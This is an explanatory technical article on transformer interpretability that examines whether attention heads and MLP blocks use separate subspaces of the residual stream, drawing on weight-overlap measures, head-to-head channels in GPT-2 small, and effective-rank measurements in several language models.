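# Whether attention heads or MLP blocks specialise to distinct subspaces of the residual stream

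## How heads and MLPs read from and write to the residual stream

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers for each one. A stack of layers revises these vectors, and the model predicts the next token from the last token's final vector. Researchers call a token's vector, as it changes through the layers, its residual stream. Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks both update this stream. Attention heads copy information from one token's vector to another's, while MLP blocks transform each token's vector separately. Each component computes something from the stream and adds the result back, rather than replacing the vector.

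All components therefore read from and write to the same residual stream, which raises the question of whether heads and MLPs use separate subspaces of it. If they did, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what trained networks compute, might be able to study a head by itself, or find one subspace that serves source code and another that serves legal prose. Part of the answer follows from the shapes of the weight matrices and doesn't require looking at a trained model.

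### The stream as a sum

GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and a favourite subject of interpretability work, has 768 numbers per token, 12 layers and 12 heads in each layer. A layer, or decoder block, consists of an attention block (the 12 heads taken together) followed by an MLP block. The vector at position $i$ starts as an embedding of the token $t_i$ plus an embedding of the position, and every component then adds its own term. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the final vector is

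$$x_i = e(t_i) + p(i) + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_i^{l}$$

where $a_i^{l,h}$ is what head $h$ of layer $l$ adds at position $i$ and $m_i^{l}$ is what the MLP block of layer $l$ adds. The same identity holds partway up the stack, as Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, points out: the input to any layer is exactly the embeddings plus everything that earlier components wrote. (Many later models bring position in through the attention computation, and for them the term $p(i)$ drops out.)

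To make a prediction, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because matrix multiplication distributes over addition, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) can write the logits as a sum, with one term from each head, each MLP block and the embedding. These terms are not independent, because what a head in layer 10 adds depends on what the earlier layers put into the stream. Removing an early term therefore changes later ones.

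A head computes its term with four matrices. The query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each turn a 768-number vector into a 64-number one, and the output matrix $W_O$ turns 64 numbers back into 768. At position $i$ the head compares its query $W_Q x_i$ with the key $W_K x_j$ of every token $j$ up to and including the present one. It takes dot products, divides them by $\sqrt{64}$, and converts them into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. Its contribution is then

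$$a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values and outputs determine what information it moves. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this separation. It also shows why each head can be treated as a separate unit. Attention is usually described as concatenating the 64-number results of all 12 heads and multiplying them by one large matrix. This is equivalent to cutting the matrix into 12 strips of 64 columns, giving each head one strip as its own output matrix, and adding each head's output to the stream separately.

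The MLP block computes $m = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} x)$, where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are matrices, $g$ is a nonlinear function, and $x$ already includes what the same layer's attention block added. The hidden layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so GPT-2 small has 3,072 per layer. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with one fixed direction, applies $g$, and adds another fixed direction, scaled by the result, to the stream.

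Before each component reads the stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. All of these steps except the division are fixed operations that one can fold into the matrices that follow. The division changes only the vector's length, so it makes little difference to which directions a component responds to. It does matter when one compares the sizes of contributions, because the scale differs from token to token. The sum of logits above holds only when that scale is held constant.

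Some newer designs replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. Learned gates set how much a block reads from and writes to each stream, and a learned matrix mixes the streams between layers. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes one such design, trained to make its streams specialise. After this training, attention blocks still read from all the streams but sent most of their output to one group, while MLP blocks shifted both their reading and their writing. Ordinary models have only one stream, so any such division has to arise inside a single vector space.

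### Read and write subspaces

A direction in the stream is a pattern over the 768 coordinates, and the dot product of a vector with that direction measures how much of the pattern the vector contains. Two directions are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, so a component can write along one without changing what another component reads along the other. A subspace is the set of all vectors formed by adding multiples of some set of directions. For example, two non-parallel directions in a room span a plane. The dimension of a subspace is the smallest number of directions needed to span it, and the rank of a matrix is the dimension of the subspace that its outputs fill.

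A component's write subspace consists of the directions in which its output matrix can add to the residual stream. A head's output is a weighted sum of the 64 columns of $W_O$, so whatever the text or attention pattern, it stays within a subspace of at most 64 dimensions in the 768-dimensional stream. An MLP block's output matrix has 3,072 columns, which span the whole stream unless training has aligned them in an unusual way.

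On the input side, a component's read subspace consists of the directions to which its input matrices respond. A head has three input matrices, for queries, keys and values, and each can read a different set of up to 64 dimensions. The table gives the upper limits for GPT-2 small.

| Unit | Most dimensions it can read | Most dimensions it can write |
|---|---|---|
| One attention head | 64 each for queries, keys and values (192 in all) | 64 |
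| One attention block (12 heads) | 768 | 768 |
| One MLP neuron | 1 | 1 |
| One MLP block (3,072 neurons) | 768 | 768 |

Since whole blocks can usually reach every direction, it is more useful to ask which directions they reach strongly. The standard tool for this is the singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix $M$ as $U \Sigma V^{\top}$. Applying $M$ then means measuring the input along a set of mutually orthogonal directions ($V$), multiplying each measurement by its own gain (the singular values in $\Sigma$), and sending the results out along a second set of mutually orthogonal directions ($U$). The number of nonzero gains is the rank. Keeping only the directions with the largest gains gives a narrower read or write subspace than the strict definition does, but the researcher has to choose a cut-off.

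*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) applies such a cut-off to a toy transformer that learns addition modulo 97, with a 128-dimensional stream and 11 directions kept per matrix. The subspace that attention writes to nearly coincides with the one the MLP reads from, with an average cosine of 0.92, where 1 would mean identical subspaces. The MLP's own read and write subspaces score only 0.33, somewhat above the roughly 0.25 expected for random subspaces of this size. A toy model is weak evidence about language models, but in any transformer, a later component can use what an earlier one wrote only if its read subspace overlaps the earlier one's write subspace. If every component read and wrote only in its own separate subspace, none could communicate through the stream. Any separation must therefore be between writers, or between groups of components that don't exchange information.

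### Counting the dimensions

The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small have 12 × 64 = 768 output dimensions in total, which is exactly the width of the residual stream. Each head could therefore write to its own 64-dimensional subspace, orthogonal to all the others, though nothing in training requires this.

The residual stream is too small for every head across the model's layers to write to a separate subspace. The 144 heads have 9,216 output dimensions in total, twelve times the stream's 768. The MLP blocks add 36,864 neurons, each with its own output direction. Space is even tighter for reading, since the heads in a single layer have up to 2,304 read dimensions, three times the stream's width.

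The overlap between two heads' write subspaces can be measured by taking a random vector from one and computing the share of its squared length that falls inside the other. For two randomly placed heads, this share averages 64/768, or 1/12. If all 144 heads use their 64 dimensions evenly, the average over all pairs cannot fall below 1/13, which is exactly the average in a model where every layer divides the stream perfectly among its heads. The average overlap is nearly useless as a test of specialisation, because perfect division within layers and random placement give almost the same number. Only the spread over individual pairs of heads can distinguish the two.

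The count assumes that heads use all the dimensions they have, which has to be checked by measurement. If each head put nearly all of its output into five directions, 144 heads would need only 720 directions and could all write to orthogonal subspaces.

Sharing a subspace need not cause severe interference, either, because models can use superposition, which means representing more features (properties of the input, each with its own direction) than there are dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has only 768 exactly orthogonal directions but vastly more that are almost orthogonal; two random directions in it have a typical cosine of about 0.04. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to represent features in fewer dimensions than there were features. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always active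 kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were mostly inactive, the network stored more than two, at non-right angles, with some interference between them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes superposition in the residual stream, which compresses features that the model has already computed, from superposition among MLP neurons, where the model computes with more features than it has neurons.

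Superposition also makes it harder to tell whether components use distinct subspaces. Whole channels of information in the stream may be in superposition with each other, just as single features can be. If so, no clean geometric boundary separates the channels, even if each works well enough on its own. The stream may therefore not divide into separate vector spaces, one for each channel, though *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that it is tempting to treat it that way.

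### What the 2021 framework claimed

The idea of the residual stream as a communication channel comes mainly from Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic. Their paper combines results that hold for any standard transformer with guesses about what trained models do, and later writers have not always distinguished between the two.

If one component writes to the residual stream with the matrix $W_O^1$ and a later one reads from it with $W_I^2$, the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ gives the virtual weights that connect them directly, however many layers apart they are. If the earlier component's write subspace is orthogonal to the later one's read subspace, the product is zero and there is no direct connection. Researchers can use these products to investigate, without running the model on any text, which components can affect each other.

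Algebra also shows that what the architecture can compute does not depend on a privileged basis. Every component reaches the stream through matrices, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate all the matrices to match, and have a model with the same behaviour and entirely different coordinates. Trained models nevertheless favour some coordinates over others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional stream and found 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer that took on extreme values. They then trained a variant with a simpler normalisation, rotated all of its matrices at random, and saw almost no change in its loss. So the model's behaviour does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but something in training still favours particular ones. They mainly suspected Adam, the usual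 optimisation algorithm, which rescales the update to each parameter separately, though they did not claim to have proved it. A follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, argues for this explanation by comparing Adam with plain gradient descent, which produces the same model whether or not one rotates the parameters before training. A list of coordinates is therefore a poor way to define the subspace a component uses, and a few very large coordinates can make two sets of activations look more alike than they otherwise would.

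"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) is more tentative about subspaces and bandwidth. It says that layers can send different information to different later layers by storing it in different subspaces, and that heads, being small, "can very easily write to completely disjoint subspaces and not interact". This claims only that there is room for heads to do so, and it fits the heads of one layer far better than all the heads of a deep model. The paper also says that the stream's dimensions are likely to be in very high demand. It gives the example of layer 25 in a 50-layer model, where the earlier layers have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers have as many again.

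"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that token embeddings and unembeddings mostly used a small fraction of the dimensions, which left the rest free for the layers. Some MLP neurons had output directions nearly opposite to their input directions, and some heads that attended mainly to the present token seemed to write back the negative of what they read. The paper interprets these neurons and heads as hints of "memory management", in which a component clears out information so that later ones can reuse the space. If that is right, two components in distant layers may use the same subspace without interfering with each other, and the overlap in their weights would overstate the conflict between them.

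The detailed analysis behind this covered models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. Its original diagram of a two-layer model showed only one first-layer head with much influence on the second layer. This was later traced to a bug in the code, and the corrected diagram showed more interaction between heads. Work on full models suggests still more interaction. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) finds that most earlier heads write something into the query or key subspace of each later head, and Wang, studying seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, finds that most pairs of heads are either more or less aligned than chance.

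### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that transformers "specialise by subspace" can mean three things, none of which implies another: that different components write to different subspaces, that content categories such as source code, research papers and news articles occupy different subspaces of the stream, or that different components are active for different categories.

Two heads can write into orthogonal subspaces and still be equally active on code and on news, so that neither is specific to one category. Conversely, one head may be active only on code and another only on news while both write along the same direction, such as one that raises the score of a closing bracket. A single MLP block may also add one direction for code and another for news, which separates the categories in the residual stream without different blocks handling different categories.

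A head's weights determine which subspace it can write to, so comparing weights can help show whether components write to different subspaces. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares heads by the subspaces their weight matrices span. But weights don't show which texts make a head write strongly, and the weights of a whole MLP block leave it able to write almost anywhere in the residual stream. Wang says that a map drawn from weights shows which channels a model permits, not how much they are used. The two are related, though. In GPT-2 small, pairs of neurons whose write and read directions line up closely also had correlated activations on natural text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. Finding where in its permitted subspace a component actually writes requires recording its outputs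 on real text.

Whether categories of text occupy different subspaces is a question about activations. Researchers collect stream vectors for each category and compare their directions, or they train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the category from the vector. In a 768-dimensional stream, a probe can perfectly separate two categories that differ along only one direction, though hardly anyone would say they occupy different subspaces. A successful probe also doesn't show which component produced the difference or whether the model uses it.

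The obvious way to test whether different components are active for different categories of text is to measure the size of each component's output on each category. Ablation tests which components the model needs, which activity alone cannot show. One switches a component off, or replaces its output with an average, and measures how much worse the model gets on code and on news. However, ablation understates the importance of a component when others can take over its role. Wang found this with induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Freezing the five heads in GPT-2 small known for induction removed 60.8% of the ability. Freezing a group of thirty that included those five removed 94.7%, even though freezing any one of the other twenty-five alone had almost no effect.

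## How far the weights of different heads overlap

A researcher can compare the read and write subspaces of different heads from their weights, without running any text through the model. This requires a measure of overlap and an estimate of how much overlap to expect by chance.

### Principal angles and the Projection Kernel

Two lines through the same point meet at one angle, but comparing two 64-dimensional subspaces takes 64 angles, called principal angles. To find the first, one picks a unit vector from each subspace so that their dot product, which is the cosine of the angle, is as large as possible. One then finds each remaining angle by repeating the search among vectors orthogonal to those already picked. For example, two different planes through the same point in a room always share a line, so their first principal angle is zero, and the second is the angle at which the planes meet.

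In practice there is no need to search. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are orthogonal unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of $U^{\top}U'$ are the cosines. Yamagiwa and colleagues measure the overlap between heads by adding up the squares of these cosines, which gives a quantity called the Projection Kernel:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i = \lVert U^{\top}U' \rVert_F^2$$

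The expression on the right is the sum of the squares of the entries of $U^{\top}U'$. The kernel is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 64 for identical ones. If two heads shared exactly ten directions and were otherwise orthogonal, the kernel would be 10, so one can read it loosely as the number of shared dimensions. However, 64 pairs of directions that each have a cosine of 0.4 also give a value of about 10.

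The chance level is easy to calculate. For two random subspaces, $U^{\top}U'$ has 64 × 64 entries, each the dot product of two unrelated unit vectors. In 768 dimensions the square of such a dot product averages 1/768, so the expected total is

$$\frac{64 \times 64}{768} \approx 5.3$$

out of a possible 64, which is the same 1/12 share as before. Yamagiwa and colleagues also derive an approximate spread around this value, and for GPT-2 small the standard deviation comes to about 0.11. A pair of heads that scores 6 is therefore about six standard deviations above chance, even though it shares less than one extra dimension. Statistical significance says little here about whether an overlap is large enough to matter. Single angles can mislead too: the closest pair of directions in two random subspaces of this size has a cosine of about 0.55, which looks like real alignment to anyone who hasn't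 worked out the baseline.

### Why composition scores favour a few directions

The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021, is an older measure of how strongly one head's output feeds into a later head's input. It uses two matrix products. The OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, turns what a head reads at the token it attends to into what it writes. The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, gives the attention score between two stream vectors. If $M_1$ is the OV matrix of the earlier head and $M_2$ is the relevant matrix of the later one, the score is

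$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\lVert M_2 M_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert M_2 \rVert_F \, \lVert M_1 \rVert_F}$$

An effect on the later head's keys is called key composition, and $M_2$ is then that head's QK matrix. For query composition, $M_2$ is the transpose of the QK matrix, and for value composition it is the head's OV matrix.

The singular value decomposition shows what the score measures. Let $u_j$ be the earlier head's output directions, $v_i$ the later head's input directions, and $w_j$ and $w'_i$ each direction's share of its matrix's total squared gain. Then

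$$\mathrm{CS}^2 = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w'_i \, w_j \, (v_i \cdot u_j)^2$$

The Projection Kernel is the same sum without the weights. Suppose each head has one direction with a gain of 10 and 63 with a gain of 1, so the strong direction accounts for 61% of the squared gain. If the two strong directions coincide and all the others are orthogonal, the composition score is 0.61, compared with about 0.04 for unrelated heads. The Projection Kernel, however, is 1, far below chance. If the heads instead share twenty of their weak directions and nothing else, the kernel is 20, nearly four times chance, while the composition score is 0.03, slightly below chance.

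Real heads are often closer to the first case. Yamagiwa and colleagues took the pairs of GPT-2 small heads with the highest composition scores and sorted the 4,096 terms behind each score. For most of these pairs, the largest ten to a hundred terms made up most of the total. They also point out that the score depends on matrices that may be irrelevant, since the OV matrix includes the earlier head's value weights even when one only wants to know where that head writes. The Projection Kernel has the opposite weakness because it weights all of a head's directions equally, including those through which the head passes almost nothing.

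The choice of measure matters most for the strongest links. Across all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small, the two measures give similar rankings, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the rank correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19.

### Which heads overlap in GPT-2 small

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared matrices of the same type (queries with queries, outputs with outputs and so on) across all pairs of heads and found an average Projection Kernel of 7.65. Random placement would give 5.3, and a model in which every layer divided the stream perfectly among its heads would give 4.9. The heads therefore share some directions more than they would by chance, but the excess is modest, equivalent to 2.3 extra shared dimensions out of 64.

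Comparing heads within a layer is more direct, because the residual stream has enough dimensions for the heads of a single layer not to overlap at all. In most layers, and for most types of matrix, the average overlap within the layer was higher than 7.65. With depth, the overlap fell among output matrices and among value matrices, but rose among query matrices and among key matrices. The heads within a later layer therefore read and write content along more separate directions, but use more similar directions to determine where they attend.

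*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) appears to contradict this, but its measure of similarity requires more than shared subspaces. In one layer of the language model it studies, the similarity between the heads' OV matrices is close to the random level for all but one pair of heads. Two OV matrices are similar only if the heads read similar directions and turn them into similar outputs, so two heads can write to the same subspace and still score near zero. Conversely, a second measure, which weights directions by data, suggests that the two heads in the exceptional pair write to quite different subspaces, despite the similarity of their OV matrices.

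Overlap in GPT-2 small is also related to whether information can pass between the weights being compared. The overlap between an earlier head's output weights and a later head's query, key or value weights differs strongly from chance. The overlap between an earlier head's value weights and a later head's output weights is closest to chance, and no information can pass between these because a later head's output never reaches an earlier head. Even there, the spread of values doesn't quite match the random prediction, so Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using that prediction for strict significance tests.

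To test whether high overlap identifies heads that work together, they used a task for which Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified the heads in GPT-2 small, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). Given a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Duplicate-token heads mark the repeated name, inhibition heads steer attention away from it, and name-mover heads copy the other name.

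Yamagiwa and colleagues drew the twenty strongest links from head outputs to each of queries, keys and values, sixty in all. The links to queries include some from head 8.10 (layer 8, head 10, counting from zero), an inhibition head, to one name mover and two of its backups. The links to keys include several from previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, to induction heads, which use that information to continue a repeated sequence. Both heads have a known role in 18 of the sixty links, compared with 3 when the links were drawn using the composition score. Since 36 of the 144 heads have a known role, about four links would qualify by chance.

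Some known connections are missing from this wiring, including those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of inhibition heads. Head 4.7, which nobody had labelled, stands out because its value weights align with what many earlier heads write and its output weights align with what many later heads read. It attends mostly to its own position, so it may act as a relay, though later heads could also read the same information directly from the stream.

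Heads with the same role also tend to share subspaces. A randomly chosen pair with the same role overlapped more than a randomly chosen pair without a shared role about 81% of the time. The clearest case was the key weights of the six induction heads. When all 10,296 pairs were ranked by key overlap, the average precision for the 15 induction pairs was 0.69, compared with about 0.001 for a random ranking. This is evidence against each head having its own subspace, and suggests that any division is between groups of heads with different functions. The evidence for that grouping comes from one task, although the Projection Kernel was also better than the composition score at finding the relevant heads in two other small language models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

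### Channels one or two dimensions wide

Two heads may use only a small part of the overlap that their weights allow. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the part in use, starting from pairs of GPT-2 small heads already known to interact in the name task. The ordinary composition score did not reliably rank these pairs above random ones. They therefore split each OV matrix into its 64 singular components:

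$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=0}^{63} \sigma_k \, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each component projects the stream onto one direction $v_k$, multiplies the result by a gain $\sigma_k$, and writes it along another direction $u_k$. Scoring the components separately showed the overlap between heads much more clearly. One component of inhibition head 8.6 had a composition score with name mover 9.9 five standard deviations above the average for 8.6's components. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant component. In duplicate-token head 3.0, two components stood out as inputs to the inhibition heads' values. These channels thus use only one or two of the 64 dimensions each head could write to.

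To check that the model uses the channels, Merullo and colleagues defined an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated one. Deleting the dominant component from a single inhibition head usually lowered this score by 7 to 14%, although deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect. Keeping only the dominant component in each inhibition head reduced the average score from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the component with the largest gain reduced it to 0.04. The channel components ranked only second, third or seventh by gain in their heads, so a measure that emphasises large gains can easily miss them.

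Next they replaced an inhibition head's output with its channel direction multiplied by a number they chose, so that the text no longer influenced the output. Changing this number moved 9.9's attention between the first and second names in the sentence, regardless of which was correct. Control components had no such effect. The channel therefore carries a position, something like "avoid the first name", rather than the name itself. On ordinary web text, the inhibition heads were active mainly in lists and other places where a writer avoids repetition. Such a channel divides the stream by function and could work the same way in a news article and a legal contract, so it isn't evidence that subject matters have their own subspaces.

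*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that an intervention of this kind can mislead, because changing a subspace may alter the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. In response, Merullo and colleagues swapped the channel values between nearly identical sentences. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name, and the model switched to the other name in 35% of cases. On these two measures, a baseline from the earlier paper had scored −8% and 0%, while a direction optimised for the task scored 111.5% and 45.1%. The channels come close to the optimised direction even though the method found them in the weights without fitting them to the task.

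The method found no comparable channel for key composition. No single component dominated the connection between previous-token head 4.11 and the keys of induction head 5.5. But links from 4.11 to the keys of induction heads score among the highest on the Projection Kernel, which counts all 64 directions equally. The connection could produce both results if it uses many directions at once. A previous-token head has to pass on which of some 50,000 tokens came before, and this would need far more directions than the position an inhibition head has to indicate. Neither paper tests this explanation.

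### When list items crowd a three-dimensional subspace

A pointer needs only two settings when a sentence has two names. To test more items, Merullo and colleagues wrote prompts in which the first sentence lists objects to buy and the second repeats all but one of them in a different order, leaving the model to supply the missing object. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

With more than two objects, moving along a single channel direction could steer head 9.9 to the first or last object, but not to most of those in between. Merullo and colleagues therefore used the subspace spanned by the three most important inhibition components. They set the components to each point of a grid, from −100 to 100 in steps of 10 along each axis, and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most on average.

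The subspace was divided into regions, one for each position in the list. The first and last objects each had their own region, and each additional object took up a wedge between them. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges became thin and began to break up.

They then set the three components to a region that matched the correct object's position and measured the model's accuracy. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four. The gains shrank as the lists grew, which fits the idea that the subspace has limited capacity.

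This repair is impractical because the researchers had to know where the answer was before they could choose the region. But the experiment does show that the model has a usable set of pointers and often fails to select the right one. The evidence that crowding causes the remaining errors is weaker. The regions break up at about the lengths where accuracy is poor, but longer lists also make the task harder in other ways, and no experiment tested whether accuracy would recover if the model had a larger subspace.

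Merullo and colleagues also found an inhibition head with one dominant component in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size from another family, but whether larger models use the same kind of subspace remains untested. Models of up to 6.9 billion parameters also performed worse as the lists grew, though the decline was slower, and Pythia-6.9B still performed well with up to about ten objects.

### What weights leave out

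A prediction made from weights can fail on real text if it leaves out part of what the weights compute. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used the first-layer weights of GPT-2 small to predict how strongly each head attends to tokens at different distances, then checked the predictions on web text. One head attended mostly to the nearest tokens, as predicted, but another attended mainly to its own token. The prediction used only the positional term, which ranged from about −40 to 0 for that head. The head's weights also contain a term that compares the tokens themselves, and its scores, from about −50 to 100, overwhelmed the positional term.

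Similarly, the words that a head's write subspace favours are weak evidence that the head handles text on that subject. Yamagiwa and colleagues projected the model's output vocabulary onto each head's write subspace and found that head 10.6 favoured words related to politics. But they found no meaningful pattern in the tokens that heads promoted on ordinary web text, perhaps because most passages have nothing to do with a given head's favoured words.

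Newer architectures make these comparisons harder. Many current models let several heads share key and value matrices, so their key and value weights overlap completely by design. Many also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, so no single QK matrix describes how a head attends. The methods above also mostly ignore layer normalisation.

The largest gap in the overlap measure is that it can't show whether a head and an MLP block specialise to distinct subspaces. An MLP block can normally write anywhere in the residual stream, so its write subspace contains every head's. Every head in the model therefore has a summed squared overlap of 64 with an MLP block, regardless of training.

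*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* gets around this by keeping only the MLP's strongest directions. In its toy addition model, attention's output directions nearly match the MLP's input directions. The MLP's output directions match the unembedding's input directions almost as closely, with an average cosine of 0.89. The match between attention and the MLP is equally close, at 0.84 to 0.95, in training runs where the model never learned to generalise, so it doesn't depend on generalisation. These figures describe communication between successive components and don't show whether attention and the MLP write to different subspaces. A model that only does arithmetic also can't show how content categories are arranged.

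Another option is to compare heads with single MLP neurons instead of whole blocks. Wang's map of language models includes both heads and neurons. This makes the comparison meaningful again, since each neuron writes in one direction, which can lie inside or outside a head's subspace. But an MLP block's output on a given token is a sum over thousands of such directions, and how much each one contributes depends on the text.

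## How many dimensions attention and MLP outputs use

To measure how much of the residual stream a component writes to, researchers run a model on a large amount of text, save the vector that an attention or MLP block adds at each token, and work out how many dimensions the vectors fill. Millions of such vectors nearly always fill every dimension, because even slight variation in every direction gives the set full rank. A useful measure therefore has to reflect how much the vectors vary along each direction.

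### Effective rank

Suppose the rows of a matrix are the recorded output vectors, with their average subtracted. Each singular value $\sigma_k$ of this matrix is then proportional to the standard deviation of the outputs along one direction. Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in 2007, converts the singular values into shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

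For example, singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Their entropy is 1.21, so the effective rank is about 3.4 out of a possible 4. Four equal singular values would give an effective rank of 4, and a single nonzero one would give 1.

Other conventions give very different numbers for the same data. Variances are proportional to the squares of the singular values, and shares based on 16, 4, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 2.3. Stable rank, which divides the total variance by the largest single variance, gives 1.4. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports low stable ranks throughout Llama 70B and concludes that attention outputs are low-dimensional. However, it measures queries, keys and values, which the model computes before the attention output. Also, one very strong direction is enough to make a stable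 rank low.

### Attention outputs fill fewer dimensions

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive comparison of attention and MLP blocks in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional stream. They collected 10 million vectors each from the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the layer, using an English corpus of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text.

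In layer 15, counting from zero, the attention output had an effective rank of about 2,500, or roughly 60% of the residual stream's dimensions. The effective ranks of the MLP output and the residual stream itself were both around 90% of those dimensions. Sampling error is negligible, since five runs on different sets of 10 million tokens gave attention ranks with a standard deviation of 0.4. The attention output's percentage rose a little with depth, from 57% in layer 7 to 65% in layer 23.

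A direction along which the outputs hardly vary could still matter to the model's predictions. To test this, Wang and colleagues kept only the $n$ directions with the most variation, discarded the rest of the output, and measured the model's loss (its prediction error). The fraction of loss recovered is

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_n}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the whole output to zero. For the attention output, 39.1% of the dimensions were enough to recover over 99% of the loss. The MLP output needed 95.3% and the residual stream 96.9%.

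The figure for the stream is hard to compare with the others, because zeroing the stream erases everything the earlier layers computed. Zeroing one attention block or one MLP block does far less damage, so those two are fairer to compare. The test also averages over ordinary text and could miss a weak direction that matters only in rare contexts. For instance, the channels of GPT-2 small's inhibition heads were not the strongest directions in those heads.

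Sparse autoencoders provide some further evidence that the directions attention outputs hardly use contain little information. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and reconstructs each activation vector from a few of them. In one autoencoder trained on attention outputs, none of the roughly 10,400 features that remained active had a cosine above 0.15 with the subspace those outputs hardly use. Wang and colleagues note that this subspace may have no features of its own, or that its signals may be too weak for the autoencoder to learn.

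The gap between attention and MLP outputs also appears in other models, including some with heads that share keys and values and some without. The residual stream's rank is less consistently high. The table gives effective ranks in the middle layer of several models, also expressed as percentages of the stream's width.

| Model and text | Stream width | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
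|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, mixed English | 768 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English | 768 | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 2,560 | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
| Qwen3-8B, code | 4,096 | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 4,096 | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |

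In Qwen3-4B, and in Qwen3-8B on code, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output, even though the stream is a sum that includes that output. This can happen when a few directions in the sum grow far larger than the rest, and many trained models have a few extremely large coordinates. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

In the two rows for Qwen3-8B, the stream's effective rank is much lower on code than on Chinese text, while the effective ranks of the attention and MLP outputs hardly change. Effective rank measures how many dimensions a set of vectors uses, not which ones, so this difference isn't evidence that code has its own subspace. The vectors for code could lie entirely within the subspace that other text uses.

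### Why the attention output has a low rank

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer, each with 128 output dimensions, so the heads of one layer could together fill all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, but they don't. Wang and colleagues found that each head actively uses close to 128 dimensions, so the loss of rank must arise mainly when the model combines the heads' outputs.

Let $z$ be the concatenated results of all the heads, and let $o = W_O z$ be what the attention block adds to the stream. The variance of $o$ along a unit direction $e$ is

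$$\mathrm{Var}(e \cdot o) = \lVert v \rVert^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(\hat v \cdot z), \qquad v = W_O^{\top} e, \quad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The strength of an output direction depends on the output matrix's gain for that direction and on how much the heads' results vary along the matching direction. The strongest output directions mostly followed the variation in the heads' results, while the weakest were weak mainly because the output matrix has low gain there. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads' write subspaces overlap, which agrees with the above-chance overlap between heads of the same layer in GPT-2 small.

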